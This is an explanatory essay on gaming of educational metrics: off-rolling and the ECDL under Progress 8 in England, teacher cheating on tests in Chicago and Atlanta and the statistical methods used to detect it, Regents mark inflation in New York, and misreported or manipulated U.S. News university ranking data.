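*Off-rolling* (2018), by the schools inspectorate Ofsted, reports that more than 19,000 pupils, about 4% of the year group, did not continue from Year 10 to Year 11 at the same school. About 30% of those who left had special educational needs, compared with 13% of all pupils. To look for suspicious schools, Ofsted used a statistical model to predict how many pupils each school would lose given its intake, and 300 schools had exceeded the prediction two years running. Ofsted treated this as a reason for inspectors to ask questions, since a few families moving away could produce the same result.

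Datalab proposed to fix this by publishing the reweighted tables, which would leave a school partly responsible for pupils after they had left. A parliamentary committee backed the idea in 2018, according to Tes. The government has since improved its records. The Department for Education's *Children missing education* counts 34,700 school-age children missing education in autumn 2025, using a data collection that became mandatory only in 2024. This figure does not measure off-rolling either. New guidance also discourages managed moves, which are arranged transfers between schools, often used for pupils at risk of exclusion. Lucas (2026) reports in *Managed moves could be 'consigned to the history books'* that full schools should no longer put such pupils ahead of their waiting lists.

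### A computer course worth a GCSE

English schools could also change which courses counted. In 2016 the government adopted a new headline measure, Progress 8, in place of the share of pupils with five good GCSEs. It removed the pass mark, so that every grade mattered. Ofsted's *Vocational qualifications, Progress 8 and 'gaming'* (2018) explains how it fits together. English and mathematics count double, taking up four of ten slots. The next three hold the pupil's best results from a list of academic subjects known as the EBacc, which includes sciences and languages. The last three, the open slots, can hold other GCSEs or approved vocational qualifications. A pupil's score is then

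(points in the ten slots − average points of pupils with the same results at age 11) ÷ 10

and the school's score is the average over its pupils. A school on +0.2 has pupils who did a fifth of a grade better per slot than similar pupils elsewhere.

The European Computer Driving Licence (ECDL) is a certificate in using a computer and common applications. BCS, the chartered institute for IT, introduced a version for schools in September 2013. It was on the government's approved list, so it could fill an open slot and count as much as a two-year GCSE in art or drama.

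Much of the ECDL's early publicity among schools came from the PiXL Club, a network that aimed to raise results at its 1,300 member schools. PiXL was an intermediary, meaning a firm or network that discovers, sells or spreads ways of raising a score. Phillips reports in *Uptake of three-day ICT 'GCSE' soars 2,000 per cent* that in 2015 PiXL encouraged its members to consider the ECDL, and told them that some schools were planning a three-day intensive course once the other GCSEs were over. PiXL suggested the ECDL as an "insurance policy" for "vulnerable" pupils who might otherwise miss five good GCSEs, which was still the measure that mattered. A comment under the article, apparently from BCS, disputed the three-day figure, saying that most pupils took 12 or 24 months and that nobody could teach the course in three days.

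Schools no longer had any reason to limit the ECDL to borderline pupils under Progress 8, because a high grade helped the school whoever earned it. The number of certificates rose from 26,250 in the year to June 2015 to 117,200 the following year, according to Staufenberg's *Fast-track ECDL IT qualification pass rate soars by 350%*. Almost one pupil in five took the ECDL in 2016. By 2017 there were 150,000 entries, more than a quarter of the year group, and 209 schools entered over 95% of their pupils.

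PiXL clearly helped to spread the idea, but some schools already had it, and nobody has shown how many entries were due to the network. FFT Education Datalab points out that Progress 8 is a zero-sum measure, so once some schools gain from a course, others have a reason to copy them.

BCS attributed the early growth to the course being new and to schools wanting to teach digital literacy alongside computer science. That may explain some of the growth, but it doesn't explain what happened at a school Staufenberg describes, which entered 196 of its 228 pupils for both the ECDL and a GCSE in information and communication technology. Every pupil who took the ECDL passed, while only 40% passed the GCSE.

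### What a distinction was worth

FFT Education Datalab compared the points for each ECDL grade in 2016 with the average GCSE points of the pupils who got that grade.

| ECDL grade | Points awarded | Average GCSE points of the same pupils | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starred distinction | 8 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Distinction | 7 | 4.6 | 2.4 |
| Merit | 6 | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| Pass | 5 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

Some pupils may have been better with computers than at their other subjects, but it is hard to believe that all these groups were, and by so much. For a pupil with a distinction, 2.4 extra points spread over ten slots raise the average by 0.24, if the slot would otherwise have held a GCSE at the pupil's usual standard, which it might not have.

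| What the slot would otherwise hold | Points gained from a distinction | Change in ten-slot average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | +0.70 |
| A weak GCSE worth 3 points | 4 | +0.40 |
| A GCSE at the pupil's average, 4.6 | 2.4 | +0.24 |
| A GCSE worth 7 points | 0 | 0 |

The course helped most when a pupil had too few eligible subjects, and added nothing if the pupil already had good grades in every slot. Two schools that entered equal shares of their pupils could therefore gain very different amounts from it. A school might also gain by using the time saved for extra lessons in English or mathematics, which counted double.

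Progress 8 compares a school's pupils with everyone else's, so a school kept only part of the 0.24 gain. If a fifth of pupils nationally gain 0.24, the national average rises by about 0.05. A school that enters everybody is then about 0.19 ahead, and a school that enters nobody is about 0.05 behind without having changed anything. Datalab found similar effects when it replaced the ECDL points with the GCSE averages. Some heavy users lost almost 0.2, while schools with few or no entries tended to gain slightly. The scores of 123 schools changed by more than 0.15.

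The change made less difference to which schools fell below the government's minimum standard of −0.5. Twenty of the 294 schools below it would have risen above it, and 26 other schools would have fallen below.

On the separate parts of the score, the 209 schools that entered nearly everyone in 2017 averaged −0.09 in English, +0.01 in mathematics and −0.06 in the EBacc subjects, but +0.88 in the open slots. Weighted by the number of slots, these come to +0.23 overall, all of it from the open slots. Either these schools were very good at teaching a few subjects and ordinary at the rest, or they had chosen courses with generous grades. Ofsted acknowledges that some would have had a positive score anyway.

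### Removal and a substitute

The authorities began to respond in 2016. In June, Ofsted told inspectors to look out for schools that entered pupils for qualifications to improve their league-table position. The exams regulator, Ofqual, asked exam boards to justify the teaching time they claimed for their courses. In February 2017 the Department for Education left the ECDL off its list for the 2019 tables because it judged that the course lacked the characteristics of a technical award, as Dickens reports in *Government drops 'fast-track' ECDL qualification from league tables*. The following month it also removed the course from the 2018 tables, although schools had already started teaching it to the pupils concerned, according to Tes' *Schools won't be judged on fast-track ECDL IT qualification from next year* (2017).

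Datalab's figures for the next results, published in Schools Week's *Progress 8 scores plummet at schools that used controversial ECDL qualification*, show which schools had been relying on the ECDL.

| Share of pupils entered for ECDL in 2017 | Average Progress 8, 2017 | Average Progress 8, 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | 0.20 | −0.04 | −0.24 |
| 80–89% | 0.04 | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| 50–79% | −0.10 | −0.18 | −0.08 |
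| 20–50% | −0.07 | −0.07 | 0 |
| 5–19% | −0.06 | −0.01 | +0.05 |
| 0–4% | 0.04 | 0.14 | +0.10 |

The steady gradient is good evidence that the ECDL had inflated the heaviest users' scores. The size of the fall is a less reliable guide to how much. About a quarter of pupils were entered nationally, so by the earlier arithmetic, a school that had entered everyone should have dropped by around 0.18. Something else probably contributed to the 0.24. Similarly, Datalab thought the ECDL might account for half of the falls of between 0.38 and 0.48 at three academy trusts (groups of schools under one management). But if a school quickly found another generous course, its score would have fallen by less than the ECDL had raised it.

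Some schools tried to do that. An exam body called TLM offered a level 2 qualification in IT user skills, which also fitted an open slot, and by late 2017 it was turning applicants away. Staufenberg, in *Schools turn to new IT course in droves after ECDL scrapped*, reports that 7,769 "schools" had registered the previous year and that more than 14,000 would be certified in the current one. But England has only about 3,400 secondary schools, and TLM's spokesperson talked about being unable to take on all the "learners" who had been doing the ECDL, so the figures almost certainly refer to pupils. If so, the number of pupils taking the substitute had nearly doubled in a year but was still less than a tenth of the number taking the ECDL at its peak.

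TLM denied that its course was easy, and its own figures are mixed. Nearly 14% of candidates failed, compared with 2.8% who got the lowest grade in the equivalent GCSE, but 7.9% got the top grade, compared with 3.5% in the GCSE. TLM's capacity to assess candidates limited the switch, at least that year. One school leader who had used the ECDL and found the new course full complained that the schools already signed up would have an "unfair advantage".

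## Altering answers and marks

Staff who handle answer sheets can falsify results by changing the marks directly, whereas a school that exempts its weakest pupils or enters everyone for an easy course still reports true marks. Falsification tends to leave traces, such as too many erasures or a class of weak pupils who all get the same hard questions right. Researchers have used these traces to estimate how often it happens.

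### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

Every May, elementary pupils in Chicago's public schools took the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice test with one reading section and three in mathematics. Schools received the test papers a week or two early. After the test, staff "cleaned" the answer sheets by erasing stray marks and darkening faint ones, which gave them a legitimate reason to handle the sheets with an eraser. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) analysed pupils' answers to every question in grades 3 to 7 between 1993 and 2000 to look for classes where an adult had cheated.

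If a teacher changes a class's answers, the class should make a large gain that year. The same pupils should then make a small gain or a loss the next year, when nobody helps them. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's average gain from 0 to 1 against other classes in the same subject, grade and year, and calculated

SCORE = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

A class ranked 0.95 this year and 0.10 next year scores 0.90 + 0.81 = 1.71. A class with an excellent teacher might also rank 0.95, but its pupils keep much of what they learned. If they rank 0.50 the following year, they score only 1.15.

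Jacob and Levitt also examined the answers. They used pupils' backgrounds and their scores in other years to predict how likely each pupil was to choose A, B, C or D on each question. They then ranked classes on four signs of tampering:

- an unlikely block of identical answers to consecutive questions
- unusually similar answers across the whole test
- similarity concentrated on a few questions
- correct answers to hard questions from pupils who missed easy ones

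Jacob and Levitt's working paper *Rotten Apples* (2002) describes a class in which more than half the pupils gave the same answers to nine questions in a row near the end of the test. The class gained 1.7 grade equivalents, compared with an average of 0.9, and its pupils' scores fell the next year.

Honest classes can also have unusual answers, but in those classes the answers should have little to do with whether score gains later vanish. Over most of the range, classes with more unusual answers were barely more likely to have had a large, short-lived gain. The share with such gains rose sharply among the classes with the most suspicious answers. Jacob and Levitt extended the nearly flat part of the graph to estimate how common these gains would have been without cheating, and counted the excess as cheating.

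Suppose a city has 2,000 classes, and 5% of honest classes look suspicious on each measure. If the measures are unrelated, about five classes (2,000 × 0.05 × 0.05) should look suspicious on both by chance. If 25 do, then about 20 classes, or 1% of the total, have probably cheated, though these counts aren't enough to identify which ones.

In Chicago, an estimated 1.1% to 2.1% of classes cheated on any one section of the test, depending on how suspicious a class had to look to be counted. An estimated 3.4% to 5.6% cheated on at least one of the four sections. Jacob and Levitt put the minimum at 4–5% of classrooms a year, or about 200 classrooms.

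They call their estimate a minimum because the method misses a lot of cheating. They tested it by altering real answer sheets. When they corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of a class, the method caught the class only 4% of the time. It caught a little over half of classes when they corrected six consecutive answers for half the pupils, and about a third when they scattered the changes. The estimate also leaves out a practice that seemed common, in which nearly every pupil's sheet ended in a long run of the same letter. Somebody had presumably filled in the blanks, but a teacher could claim to have told pupils to guess that way.

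False alarms were rarer. When Jacob and Levitt simulated an excellent teacher who raised half the class's scores by six questions, the method wrongly flagged the class 2% of the time. For a teacher who raised every pupil's score by nine questions, the false-alarm rate in the working paper was nearly 40%, but only about one class in 1,000 made gains that large. The estimate of how common cheating was is still probably too low, but it isn't a strict minimum because it assumes that the graph for honest classes would have stayed nearly flat to the end.

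Pupils who were part of a suspicious block of matching answers one year were hardly more likely than anyone else to be part of one the next, which is evidence against pupils copying from each other. But a class that looked guilty on three sections was about 50 times as likely to look guilty on the fourth as a class that looked guilty on none of the three.

### Small changes in the stakes

In 1996 Chicago began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached national norms in reading. It also began making low-scoring pupils in certain grades repeat the year. In classes one standard deviation below average, the two policies raised the cheating rate by about 0.4 and 0.65 percentage points respectively, from a baseline of 1.1% per section. Classes well above average, which were unlikely to be affected by either policy, showed no significant change. According to the Chicago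 Reporter's account of the same research, suspected cheating rose by 75% in one year on the reading test but did not increase on the mathematics test. Only the reading test counted towards probation.

These threats were fairly mild. A school that stayed on probation could in theory lose its whole staff, but this had not happened to any elementary school.

Teachers also cheated more when it was easier. Those who gave the test to their own pupils were about 50% more likely to cheat. Cheating was 65% less common in classes that combined two grades, where a teacher had to work with two sets of correct answers to cheat. According to the working paper, teachers had tended to cheat for stronger pupils before the reforms, but afterwards they shifted towards weaker ones, who were closer to the new cutoffs.

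Altered answer sheets can't explain Chicago's rising scores. Jacob and Levitt calculated that even if each cheating teacher added two full years to pupils' reading scores, the extra cheating would have raised the city's average by only about a hundredth of a year.

### Retesting 117 classrooms

Arne Duncan, who ran Chicago's schools, read Jacob and Levitt's research and in 2002 invited them to help choose classes for the district's annual retest. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) reports that three or four weeks after the official test, specially trained staff gave 117 classes a different version and kept the answer sheets under close guard. Because the next year's scores did not exist yet, Jacob and Levitt had to choose classes using only the 2002 gains and answer patterns.

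The table gives the reading results in points. A typical pupil gains about 15 points a year. The figures for the random group combine reading and mathematics.

| Why the class was chosen | Classes | Gain on official test | Change on retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gain and suspicious answers | 51 | 28.8 | −16.2 |
| Suspicious answers only | 21 | 16.6 | −8.8 |
| Anonymous tip | 4 | 26.2 | −6.8 |
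| Large gain, normal answers | 17 | 20.6 | +0.5 |
| Random choice | 24 | 14.5 | −2.3 |

Only the suspected classes lost much on the retest, though pupils in every group knew it did not count and some may have tried less hard. The mathematics results were similar, if less stark. Scores in both groups with suspicious answers fell by more than 10 points, compared with 3.3 for classes with large gains and normal answers.

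This is strong evidence that the method could tell cheats from excellent teachers in the most extreme cases. It is weaker evidence for the 4–5% estimate, because Jacob and Levitt did not use the retest to look for the moderate cheating that the method tends to miss. Scores also fell in the four classes identified by anonymous tips, none of which had looked suspicious enough for Jacob and Levitt to choose. This hints that the method missed some cheating, but four classes are too few to support a firmer conclusion.

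The retest also showed which signs of cheating best predicted which classes would lose points. Identical blocks of answers were a poor predictor, even though they look damning. Getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong was a much better one. Classes in the top 1% on that measure fell by about 10 points more than otherwise similar classes, compared with about 3 points more for identical blocks.

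The district investigated 29 classes whose scores had fallen by more than a year's progress. It eventually fired six teachers and reprimanded three principals, according to the Chicago Maroon. Jacob and Levitt knew of only one case in the previous decade in which the district had disciplined anyone for cheating on this test.

### Atlanta

Most of the cheating in Chicago looked like the work of individual teachers, but in Atlanta, principals were often involved. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2011) had begun questioning some schools' scores more than two years before the full story came out. The state then commissioned a count of erasures on the 2009 tests. The school district investigated itself, but Georgia's governor rejected the result and ordered a new inquiry.

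The erasure analysis used a scanner to count answers that someone had changed from wrong to right. It flagged any class whose count was more than three standard deviations above the state average. By the investigators' figures, about one class in 370 would be that unusual by chance, so one flagged class does not prove cheating. But 52 of Atlanta's 90 elementary and middle schools had more than a fifth of their classes flagged, compared with 54 of about 1,800 schools in the rest of Georgia. The count for one Atlanta class was 53 standard deviations above the state average.

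The Governor's Special Investigators' *Georgia investigation into cheating in Atlanta Public Schools* (2011) reports cheating in 44 of the 56 schools examined. It names 178 educators, of whom 38 were principals and 82 confessed. The investigators concentrated on schools where erasures had already raised suspicion, so 44 of 56 is not the citywide rate.

Some teachers pointed to the right answers during the test or read them aloud. Others changed the answer sheets afterwards, sometimes at weekend gatherings or with plastic transparencies showing the correct answers. At Parks Middle School, a teacher slit open the plastic wrapping on the test booklets with a razor blade, photocopied the booklets, and resealed the wrapping with a lighter. The share of eighth-graders there who met the mathematics standard had risen from 24% to 86% in a new principal's first year. The state flagged 89.5% of the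 school's classes in 2009. In 2010, after press coverage and visits by state monitors to some of the district's schools, it flagged 4%.

*Deal releases findings of Atlanta school probe* (Office of Governor Nathan Deal, 2011) attributes the cheating in Atlanta schools mainly to pressure to meet targets. District leaders had ignored clear warnings since the winter of 2005–06. One pupil who sat under a desk and refused to take the test was given a passing score. Thousands of children missed out on extra teaching because their false scores were too high for them to qualify.

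### Marking up to the pass mark in New York

Teachers in New York could raise pupils' scores without changing their answers, because for many years they graded their own school's Regents, the state's high-school exams, which include essays and other open questions. Pupils needed 65 out of 100 in five core subjects for a Regents diploma, and 55 for a lesser diploma that the state was phasing out. Schools had to mark mathematics and science exams a second time if the first score was between 60 and 64.

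Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, studied 1.6 million core exams that New York City pupils took between 2004 and 2010. They estimated how many exams should have scored near the cutoffs by fitting a smooth curve to the number of exams at each of the other scores.

Suppose the curve predicts 5,000 exams with scores from 60 to 64, but there are only 2,800, and 2,200 more exams than predicted have a score of 65. Teachers probably raised 2,200 scores to 65, or 44% of those that would have fallen just short. Dee and colleagues found that teachers inflated a similar share, 43.9% of the scores close enough to a cutoff to be raised past it, which came to nearly 6% of all core exams.

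Other evidence rules out most innocent explanations for the bunching in New York. Only the markers had the chart that converted raw marks into final scores, so pupils could not aim for exactly 65. Dee and colleagues counted only first attempts, so resits do not explain the extra passes. Tests for younger pupils, which the state marked centrally, had cutoffs but no bunching. Teachers who were only correcting mistakes would have lowered some scores as well as raising others. In English, one more mark on an essay was usually worth four points, turning a 63 into a 67, so the surplus was spread over several scores from 65 upwards.

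The practice was nearly universal, but its rate among scores near a cutoff ranged from about 24% at the tenth-percentile school to 56% at the ninetieth.

The *Wall Street Journal* exposed the pattern in February 2011. A state official then admitted that the department had known about the odd distribution for some time. In May the state told schools to stop re-scoring exams just below the cutoffs. It later barred teachers from marking their own pupils' exams, starting in 2013. In 2012 the city tried central marking in some high schools, with teachers from other schools marking the exams. The table shows the share of scores near the 65 cutoff that teachers inflated.

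| June exams | Schools that joined the 2012 trial | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| 2011, after the ban on re-scoring | 17.2% | 13.0% |
| 2012, with central marking in trial schools only | 0.4% | 12.3% |
| 2013, with central marking everywhere | none detected | none detected |

The ban cut manipulation by roughly 80%. Central marking eliminated the rest, leaving 0.4%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The 2012 comparison is especially useful because both groups were under the ban and only the markers differed. It doesn't show whether central marking would have been enough without the ban.

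### Why the teachers did it

Given the cases in Chicago and Atlanta, pressure on schools is the obvious explanation for the inflated scores. Dee and colleagues tested this explanation with several comparisons, again using the share of scores near a cutoff that teachers inflated.

| Comparison | More pressure | Less pressure |
|---|---|---|
| After or before the city and federal accountability systems | 42.4% | 60.0% |
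| Schools that missed or met federal targets | 44.1% | 43.8% |
| Schools the city graded D or F, or A or B | 43.4% | 42.1% |
| Schools with or without staff bonuses for results | 41.3% | 44.2% |

Manipulation was more common before the accountability systems existed. Schools offered bonuses for meeting a target cheated slightly less, if anything, than schools that were not. This comparison is the most convincing because an experiment had randomly assigned schools to the bonus scheme, which paid up to $3,000 per staff member.

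The extent of manipulation depended on who was marking. Schools that inflated scores heavily in one history exam usually did so in the other, which the same teachers probably marked, but the link between most other subjects was weak. Marking habits in a subject lasted from one period to the next where the same teachers stayed, and largely disappeared where they had all left. Teachers also inflated marks in optional subjects such as physics and chemistry, so they weren't only trying to help pupils graduate.

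Dee and colleagues conclude that teachers mostly wanted to spare pupils the consequences of narrowly failing, and that this had become a norm in the city's schools. Their evidence against accountability pressure as the motive is good, but their case for kindness is weaker, because they infer it by ruling out other motives and their data did not identify individual markers. Teachers might also have wanted to avoid having the same pupils back in class. In the Chicago Reporter, Levitt suggests this as one reason why making pupils repeat a year might lead teachers to cheat, along with sympathy for the pupils and fear of looking bad. Teachers who responded to incentives in Chicago may therefore not have acted purely out of self-interest.

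Bunching at a cutoff therefore shows that somebody cared about the cutoff, but not whose interests they had in mind. In New York, teachers did the marking, but pupils had the most to lose. Scrapping the bonuses and school grades, on the assumption that teachers were acting out of self-interest, would probably have changed very little. Moving the marking to another school worked whatever the teachers' motive.

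Among pupils just below a cutoff, teachers were less likely to raise the marks of those with many absences or a record of bad behaviour. They were also less likely to raise the marks of Black and Hispanic pupils, partly because of which schools those pupils attended.

### What the extra marks did for pupils

To find out whether the inflated marks helped pupils, Dee and colleagues compared pupils near the cutoff with pupils well above it, before and after the 2011 reforms. They estimate that having a score raised above the cutoff increased a pupil's chance of graduating by 16.7 percentage points and lowered the chance of taking the courses for an advanced diploma by 9.8 points, though the second figure is much less certain.

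The averages combine very different outcomes. Dee and colleagues estimate that of 100 pupils who would have passed with a teacher's help and now fail, about 50 resit, pass within two years and graduate with an ordinary Regents diploma. About 23 would not have graduated either way. Another 17 never pass and leave without the diploma they would otherwise have received. The last 10 study more, pass the resit, and go on to advanced courses they would have skipped, mostly in mathematics. An undeserved pass in algebra would have let them move on before they had properly learned it.

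Across the city, the practice added about 1,000 graduates a year. Dee and colleagues also cite research from Sweden, where pupils whose teachers inflated their marks stayed in education six months to a year longer. But another study they cite found that pupils from American middle schools where cheating had occurred were more likely to drop out later. A generous mark on one exam may give a pupil an opportunity, whereas a false score in an earlier grade can hide a child's need for help.

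### Romania, Italy and Israel

Romania installed cameras to stop cheating in its high-stakes school-leaving exam. A study by Oana Borcan, Mikael Lindahl and Andreea Mitrut, which Dee and colleagues summarise, found that the cameras significantly reduced fraud, but that fewer poor pupils then got into college. As in New York, some pupils had benefited from the false scores.

Scores can be false even when no one wants a higher result. Dee and colleagues report that Joshua Angrist, Erich Battistin and Daniela Vuri found more manipulation in small classes in southern Italy, and traced it to teachers who cut corners when they transcribed pupils' answer sheets. An analyst who saw only the inflated results might well have assumed that the teachers wanted higher scores.

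Victor Lavy studied a scheme in Israel that offered teachers incentives and found no effect on manipulation. The bonus experiment in New York had a similar result, but teachers in Chicago manipulated scores in response to a sanction that no elementary school had yet suffered. The size of the stakes alone therefore does not predict whether teachers will falsify scores.

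## Supplying the figures behind university rankings

New York ended the inflation of exam marks by having teachers from other schools grade the exams. University rankings in the United States, by contrast, have mostly relied on figures that universities report about themselves and that nobody routinely audits. The best-known ranking, by U.S. News & World Report, began in the 1980s as a magazine feature and continued after the magazine stopped printing. A high rank can bring a university more applicants and money.

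### What goes into the formula

Thaddeus (2022), in *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia’s U.S. News Ranking*, gives the main weights in the 2022 edition.

| Part of the score | Weight |
|---|---|
| Graduation and retention rates | 35% |
| Survey of other universities' leaders | 20% |
| Spending per student | 10% |
| Class size | 8% |
| Graduates' debt | 5% |
| Entrants' test scores | 5% |
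| Faculty with a doctorate or other top degree | 3% |
| Faculty who are full-time | 1% |
| Student-faculty ratio | 1% |

Faculty pay and alumni giving made up most of the rest. For the survey, U.S. News asks presidents, provosts and admissions deans to rate other institutions. Universities collected nearly all the other figures themselves. Federal law required them to report some of these to the government, and most leading universities published others in the Common Data Set, a standard form that U.S. News helps to coordinate. Universities sent some figures only to U.S. News.

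In September 2023 U.S. News made what it called the most significant change of method in the rankings' history, according to Georgetown University. It dropped class size and faculty degrees from the formula and put more weight on how students fared. Kelchen (2023), in *Making Sense of Changes to the U.S. News Rankings Methodology*, explains that most of the data now came from outside sources, including federal databases and the publisher Elsevier. (Kelchen edits the data for a rival ranking in the magazine Washington Monthly.)

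But U.S. News still preferred universities' own figures for faculty salaries, the student-faculty ratio and the share of faculty who were full-time. If a university didn't supply them, U.S. News used federal figures. The federal figures for full-time faculty were a year older and covered a broader group of staff. Universities could therefore choose between the two sources, and Kelchen expected their data offices to work out which would help their ranking more.

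The survey kept its 20% weight even though its response rate had fallen from 68% in 1989 to 48% in 2009 and 30.8% in 2023. U.S. News also began throwing out the ratings given by universities that hadn't sent in their statistics, which Kelchen reads as an attempt to push them into taking part.

US News largely kept its method for the 2026 edition, according to ConsumerAffairs' *US News releases 2026 college rankings with few changes*. The 2027 edition, published in September 2026, uses 17 indicators. The American Bazaar's *Princeton loses No. 1 spot after 15 years in US News 2027* (2026) reports that this edition replaced the indicator for graduates' debt with one for their earnings four years after finishing, taken from federal data. The new indicator compares graduates who studied similar subjects, so a university shouldn't gain just by teaching more engineers.

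Global rankings, such as the Shanghai Ranking, rely much more on research. They get publication and citation counts from commercial databases, which take each author's university from the paper itself. A university can't send the database a false total, but it can pay for its name to appear on more papers.

### False test scores at Temple and Claremont McKenna

U.S. News ranked the online MBA at Temple University's Fox School of Business first in the country every year from 2015 to 2018. For the 2018 ranking, Fox reported that all of the programme's new students had taken the GMAT, the usual entrance test for business schools, when only about a fifth had. The false figure mattered because the ranking formula gave a programme less credit for its average GMAT score if too few students had taken the test.

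Fox had misreported other figures, including some for its part-time MBA. According to prosecutors, a statistics professor at the school had reverse-engineered the U.S. News formula, so the staff knew which numbers were worth changing. A jury convicted the former dean, Moshe Porat, of fraud in 2021, and a judge sentenced him to 14 months in prison in 2022. Prosecutors argued that students and donors had paid money relying on a ranking that Porat knew to be false.

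The false figures from Claremont McKenna, a small liberal arts college in California, were much closer to the truth. In January 2012 the college announced that a senior admissions official had been inflating its entrance test results since 2005, usually by 10 or 20 points on an exam section marked out of 800. For one year's entrants, the college had reported a median combined score of 1,410 instead of 1,400.

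A 10-point difference is unlikely to have changed many students' minds, but its small size probably helps explain how the practice lasted for more than six years, since an outsider had no reason to find 1,410 suspicious. It is easier to notice when a business school reports that all its online students took an optional test. Large and careless false figures are therefore likely to be overrepresented among known cases.

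### Checking Columbia line by line

Columbia University entered the U.S. News ranking in 18th place in 1988 and had risen to a tie for second by the 2022 edition. Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor there, wondered why and compared the figures behind the ranking with information Columbia had published elsewhere.

| Figure | In U.S. News | Thaddeus's estimate | What Thaddeus used |
|---|---|---|---|
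| Classes with under 20 students | 82.5% | 62.7–66.9% | Online class directory |
| Classes with 50 or more | 8.9% | 10.6–12.4% | Online class directory |
| Full-time faculty with a top degree | 100% | 96% at most | College bulletin and staff numbers |
| Faculty who are full-time | 96.5% | 74.1% | Columbia's report to the government |
| Students per faculty member | 6 | 8 to 11 | Published enrolment and staff numbers |
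| Spending on instruction | $3.1 billion | about $2 billion | Columbia's financial statements |

The class sizes took the most work. Thaddeus built a spreadsheet of every relevant course, using enrolments from the university's directory and old pages saved by the Internet Archive, then removed laboratory sections and other classes that the rules exclude. A class counts only if it has at least one undergraduate, which the directory doesn't show. He was left with 3,798 classes that almost certainly qualified and 939 graduate-level ones that might. He calculated the percentages once without the doubtful classes and once with them, and neither result was close to 82.5%.

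For full-time faculty, both numbers came from Columbia. By convention, a part-time teacher counts as a third of a full-time one. Columbia had told U.S. News that it had 1,601 full-time and 173 part-time faculty outside medicine, which gives

1,601 ÷ (1,601 + 173/3) = 96.5%

It had told the government it had 1,583 full-time and 1,662 part-time faculty, which gives 74.1%. U.S. News left out a few small groups that the government included, such as people covering for professors on sabbatical, but Thaddeus doubted that these could account for nearly 1,500 people.

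Other figures depended more on Columbia's choice of categories. Its financial statements for 2020 listed more than $1.2 billion of spending on patient care, a category that didn't exist in its report to the government. The totals in the two documents matched to the dollar, and Columbia seems to have reported much of the patient care to the government as instruction. Thaddeus acknowledges that different accounting rules could explain this, but New York University, which also runs a large medical centre, kept patient care separate from instruction. The classification helped Columbia because U.S. News counted instruction spending in full but scaled down research spending according to the share of students who were undergraduates, about a third at Columbia.

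Columbia's graduation rate was accurate but misleading. U.S. News reported that 96% of its undergraduates finished within six years, but this excluded students who had transferred from other universities. Transfer students made up more than 30% of Columbia's new undergraduates, and only 85% of them finished in that time. Thaddeus calculated that including them would lower the rate to 92%, enough to drop Columbia from 6th to 26th on that measure. U.S. News chose the definition, so it would be unfair to call this misreporting, but it meant that Columbia could admit more transfer students without risking its position if they struggled.

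U.S. News removed Columbia from the ranking in July 2022. In September the university admitted that it had used outdated or incorrect methods for some figures. It revised the share of classes with under 20 students to 57%, lower than Thaddeus had estimated, and the share of faculty with top degrees to about 95%. Columbia had declined to supply new data, so U.S. News used federal figures and its own estimates to rank the university 18th.

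Columbia's fall of 16 places is a poor measure of how much the wrong figures had raised its rank, because the data sources changed along with the figures. Columbia is joint 12th in the 2027 edition, which uses a formula that no longer includes class size. In 2025 it agreed to pay $9 million to settle a lawsuit by former students, without admitting wrongdoing.

### Changing the university to suit the formula

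In 2001, Clemson University in South Carolina set out to become one of the country's top 20 public universities. It rose from 38th that year to 22nd by 2008. Catherine Watt, who had worked on institutional data there, described some of the methods at a conference in 2009. One was to cut classes of 20 to 25 students to 18 or 19 and let classes that were already large grow larger.

Suppose a department teaches six classes of 22 students and a lecture of 60. It caps each class at 19 and moves the other 18 students to the lecture.

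| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Classes with under 20 students | 0 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Classes with 50 or more | 1 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| Average size of the class a student sits in | 34 | 43 |

The department's score rises sharply, and the figures it reports are true. The students in the six small classes may well be better off, but the average student is now in a bigger class. U.S. News had five size bands and kept their weights secret, perhaps to discourage such changes, but anyone could see that a class of 19 would count for more than a class of 20.

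According to Watt, Clemson's leaders also rated other universities' programmes below average in the U.S. News survey. Clemson denied this. The tactic would take little effort for any university, but one ballot among hundreds barely changes another university's average, so it works only if many universities do it or a group coordinates. In *Gaming the Metrics?*, Meho (2025) cites a case in which 21 Arab universities formed a voting syndicate in a survey for the Times Higher Education rankings. The company cancelled the effect of their votes but kept all 21 in the rankings.

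Law schools went further in reorganising themselves. The sociologists Michael Sauder and Wendy Espeland interviewed law school administrators about how the U.S. News rankings had changed their schools, and reported their findings in *The Discipline of Rankings* (2009) and related work. The rankings formula included the share of graduates employed nine months after leaving, and for years any job counted. Some schools gave their own unemployed graduates temporary jobs, such as helping in the library, that covered the date of the count.

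Admissions offices concentrated on the LSAT, the law school entrance test, because a school's median score counted heavily in the rankings. They moved scholarship money from students who needed it to applicants with high scores. Some put applicants with low scores on part-time courses, whose students didn't count towards the median, or rejected them for the first year and admitted them as transfers in the second. These tactics resembled a Texas school's exempting its weakest pupils, but they also determined who could afford to become a lawyer and where.

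U.S. News began counting part-time students in 2009. Transfers still didn't count, so a school that had put students with lower scores in its part-time course could admit them as transfers instead. U.S. News also later gave less credit for jobs that the law school paid for. Yale and other leading schools objected that this penalised them for funding graduates to work in public-interest law, where salaries are low and many employers can't afford new staff. In 2023, U.S. News restored full credit for such fellowships. The objection was reasonable, because a rule based on who pays the salary treats a year's funded work at a legal aid office, which may be exactly what a graduate wanted, the same as a month of shelving books.

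### Paying for affiliations

A university can gain credit in global rankings for research done elsewhere. If a professor in Spain also lists a Saudi university as an affiliation on a paper, publication databases typically credit the paper to both universities.

*Science* reported in 2011 that King Abdulaziz University, in Saudi Arabia, had offered highly cited researchers about $72,000 a year for part-time posts. They had to list the university as a second affiliation and spend only a few weeks a year on campus. Some who accepted said they did real work there, and the university described the scheme as a way to build up its research. But the number of highly cited researchers at a university made up a fifth of its score in the Shanghai Ranking, and hiring the same people full-time would have cost far more.

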